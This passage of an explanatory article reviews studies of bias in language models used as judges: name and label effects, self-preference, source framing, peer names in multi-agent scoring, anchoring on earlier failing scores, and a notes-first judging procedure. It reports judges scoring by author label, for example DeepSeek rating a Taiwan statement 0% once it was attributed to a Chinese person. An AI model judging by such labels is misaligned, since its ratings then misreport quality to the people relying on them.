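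The experiment used only ten titles, though, which is too few to show how names affect judgments of other kinds of writing. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't report how many times each judge voted.

As with human readers, a small bias is easier to see when the judge has to pick a winner. If a judge would score one post 8.0 and another 7.9, a name that raised the weaker post's score by 0.2 would reverse the choice every time. When the same judges instead scored coherence, informativeness and conciseness, the names changed their scores by at most 12 points out of 100.

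### How both results can hold

Answer Rank Bias can't detect a reputation effect that all the judges share. Suppose Claude ranks its own answer 2nd and the other judges rank it 4th on average, for a bias of +2. If seeing the name "Claude" moves that answer up one place in every ranking, the ranks become 1st and 3rd, and the bias is still +2. In the blog experiment, the name "Claude" helped an answer with all three judges and the name "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. Ansari and colleagues don't report whether any model's overall rank changed when its name was visible, so the small drop in self-preference they found doesn't rule out a reputation effect.

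The medical study also used only true names. If a judge already favours its own answer because of the text, a true name may give it no new information. A false name can lead the judge to favour a different answer than it would from the text alone.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of labels from that of writing style by having judges rate selections of prewritten sentences. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated the selections out of 7.

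Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But selections scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model". The increase was about the same whether the label was true or false.

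Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, using the style-matching instructions from the Stanford study of research ideas. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Names still affect newer models' ratings, though the average effects are small. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate four documents he wrote, with filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Across 10,944 ratings, AI names changed the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10 compared with human or neutral names. GPT and Gemini gave lower scores under AI names, and Claude gave higher ones.

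The effects on some individual documents were larger than these averages. Sonnet scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Four documents are too few to show which kinds of text gain or lose points, so Popov also tested 90 AI-written texts. All three judges scored these texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names.

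### Labels that change what the judge is assessing

A label can also affect how a judge interprets the task. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, one that gave no source and nine that attributed the statement to different authors. When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer.

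Agreement fell for all four judges when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek justified the 0% by saying that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. It assessed whether the view suited the author instead of assessing the statement, as the task required.

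Three of the four models also agreed less with statements when the prompt named the model itself as the author. Chae and colleagues found the opposite, so telling a model that it wrote a text doesn't always make it judge the text more favorably. Agreeing with a political claim is a different task from rating a set of story ingredients, which may explain the difference.

### Removing names from a group of cooperating models

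When models work together, a judge can learn the other models' names in several ways. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, studied a system called TRUST, in which three models score political statements from −2 to +2 on qualities such as factual argument. A fact-checking model sends them notes beforehand. If their scores differ enough, each model sees the scores and reasons of the other two and can revise its own. Both the notes and the scores come with the name of the model that produced them.

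Dietrich measured how far each model moved towards the average of the other two when it revised its score. Removing the names from the shared scores, but not from the fact-checker's notes, changed this movement by at most 0.018 points. Removing them everywhere had slightly larger effects. Models in groups of three copies of one model moved 0.030 to 0.087 points less, and those in a group of three different models moved 0.031 points more.

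Dietrich concludes that names in the two places have opposite effects, so removing only some of them can hide a real bias. The data are too noisy to support this. None of the differences is statistically significant, and when Dietrich ran the condition with all names visible twice, the results differed by up to 0.062 points, which is more than most of the supposed effects. Removing names everywhere is still sensible because it takes almost no effort, but this study doesn't show that it makes the scores fairer.

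### Earlier scores

Developers often have a judge score a draft, send it back for revision if it fails, and score the new version. If the old score stays in the prompt, it can affect the new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested eight judges on 20 texts that stayed the same throughout. Each prompt contained either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4 out of 5.

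Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the full history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. Every earlier score was a fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise later ones.

The note about revision partly separates the effect of the score from the effect of being told that the text has been revised. The table shows two tests of GPT-4.1, one on a single piece of creative writing and the other on 222 marketing messages that an older program had misclassified under a company's content rules.

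| Information in the prompt | Average score for the creative writing | Misclassified messages that GPT-4.1 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 5.00 | 21.6% |
| A note that this is a revision | 4.80 | 23.0% |
| Full history with the earlier score or label | 4.36 | 11.3% |

The note accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop on the creative writing. The other 0.44 points came when the earlier score was added, but the attempt number was added at the same time and may have contributed. Separating their effects would require a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score.

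The size of the earlier score made almost no difference on this text, where a 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as a 3.9 did. If GPT-4.1 had started from the displayed number and adjusted, the 1.0 should have lowered its score more. It may instead have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

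With the marketing messages, the note about revision made little difference, but showing the old label nearly halved the number of corrections. Human raters similarly rely too much on an AI's wrong verdict when they see it. Of 167 other messages that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly without any history, it got 17 wrong when the prompt showed a particular false label, choosing that label each time.

Telling the judge to ignore the history worked on one task but not on another. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate on messages the older program had classified correctly, whether or not it saw the false label. But the full history still lowered a summary's score by 0.46 points with the warning, compared with 0.43 without it. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. Deleting the old score is safer, unless the judge needs it for the task.

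### Writing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure for judges that can still see such information. They gave five small open models 1,000 pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same language model and were meant to be equally good. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

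The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older summarising software. They also tried swapping the labels, or using labels that gave no information about quality. The table shows how often judges chose Summary 1 when they gave a verdict directly.

| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled "language model" | Labels swapped | Irrelevant badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
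| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The labels changed the verdicts, but the judges weren't just favouring language models. If they had been, swapping the labels would have moved their votes to Summary 2. The swap made no difference for Qwen, so the label-swap formula from earlier gives b = 0. The formula also predicts that Qwen would choose Summary 1 in 75% of cases without labels, but the actual figure was 46%. The presence of a label seems to have affected these judges more than its wording did, perhaps by making them fall back on the summary numbered 1.

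The procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge work in this order:

1. Write short notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passage that supports each note. The judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. Lock the notes so that the judge can't change them later.
3. Score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
4. Combine the scores into a verdict, with a one-sentence reason that refers to the notes.

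For example, the judge might note that Summary 2 dates a treaty to 1974 when the document gives 1947, and quote both passages. It must then lower Summary 2's accuracy score because of that note, and can't add a vague complaint about quality to fit a label.

With this procedure, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties, and none of the labels changed these figures much. When the judges picked a winner, they split almost evenly between the two summaries. Listing the four criteria without locking any notes worked much less well. With only the criteria listed, when Summary 1 had the "language model" label, Gemma chose it in 680 pairs and Summary 2 in 105.

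A judge that calls nearly everything a tie will ignore labels, but it may also miss real differences. Most of these pairs really were ties, so they can't show how often judges miss real differences. In a separate test, judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to a much weaker one from older software, but the paper doesn't state which procedure they used.

The judge can still see the labels while it writes its notes, so removing them is better where possible. The procedure is more useful for clues within the text. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition or made it sound more confident, judges using locked notes shifted at most 2% of their verdicts towards it, while judges that gave a verdict directly shifted 4% to 11%. Because both summaries in each main pair came from the same model, the study can't show whether the procedure also reduces self-preference.
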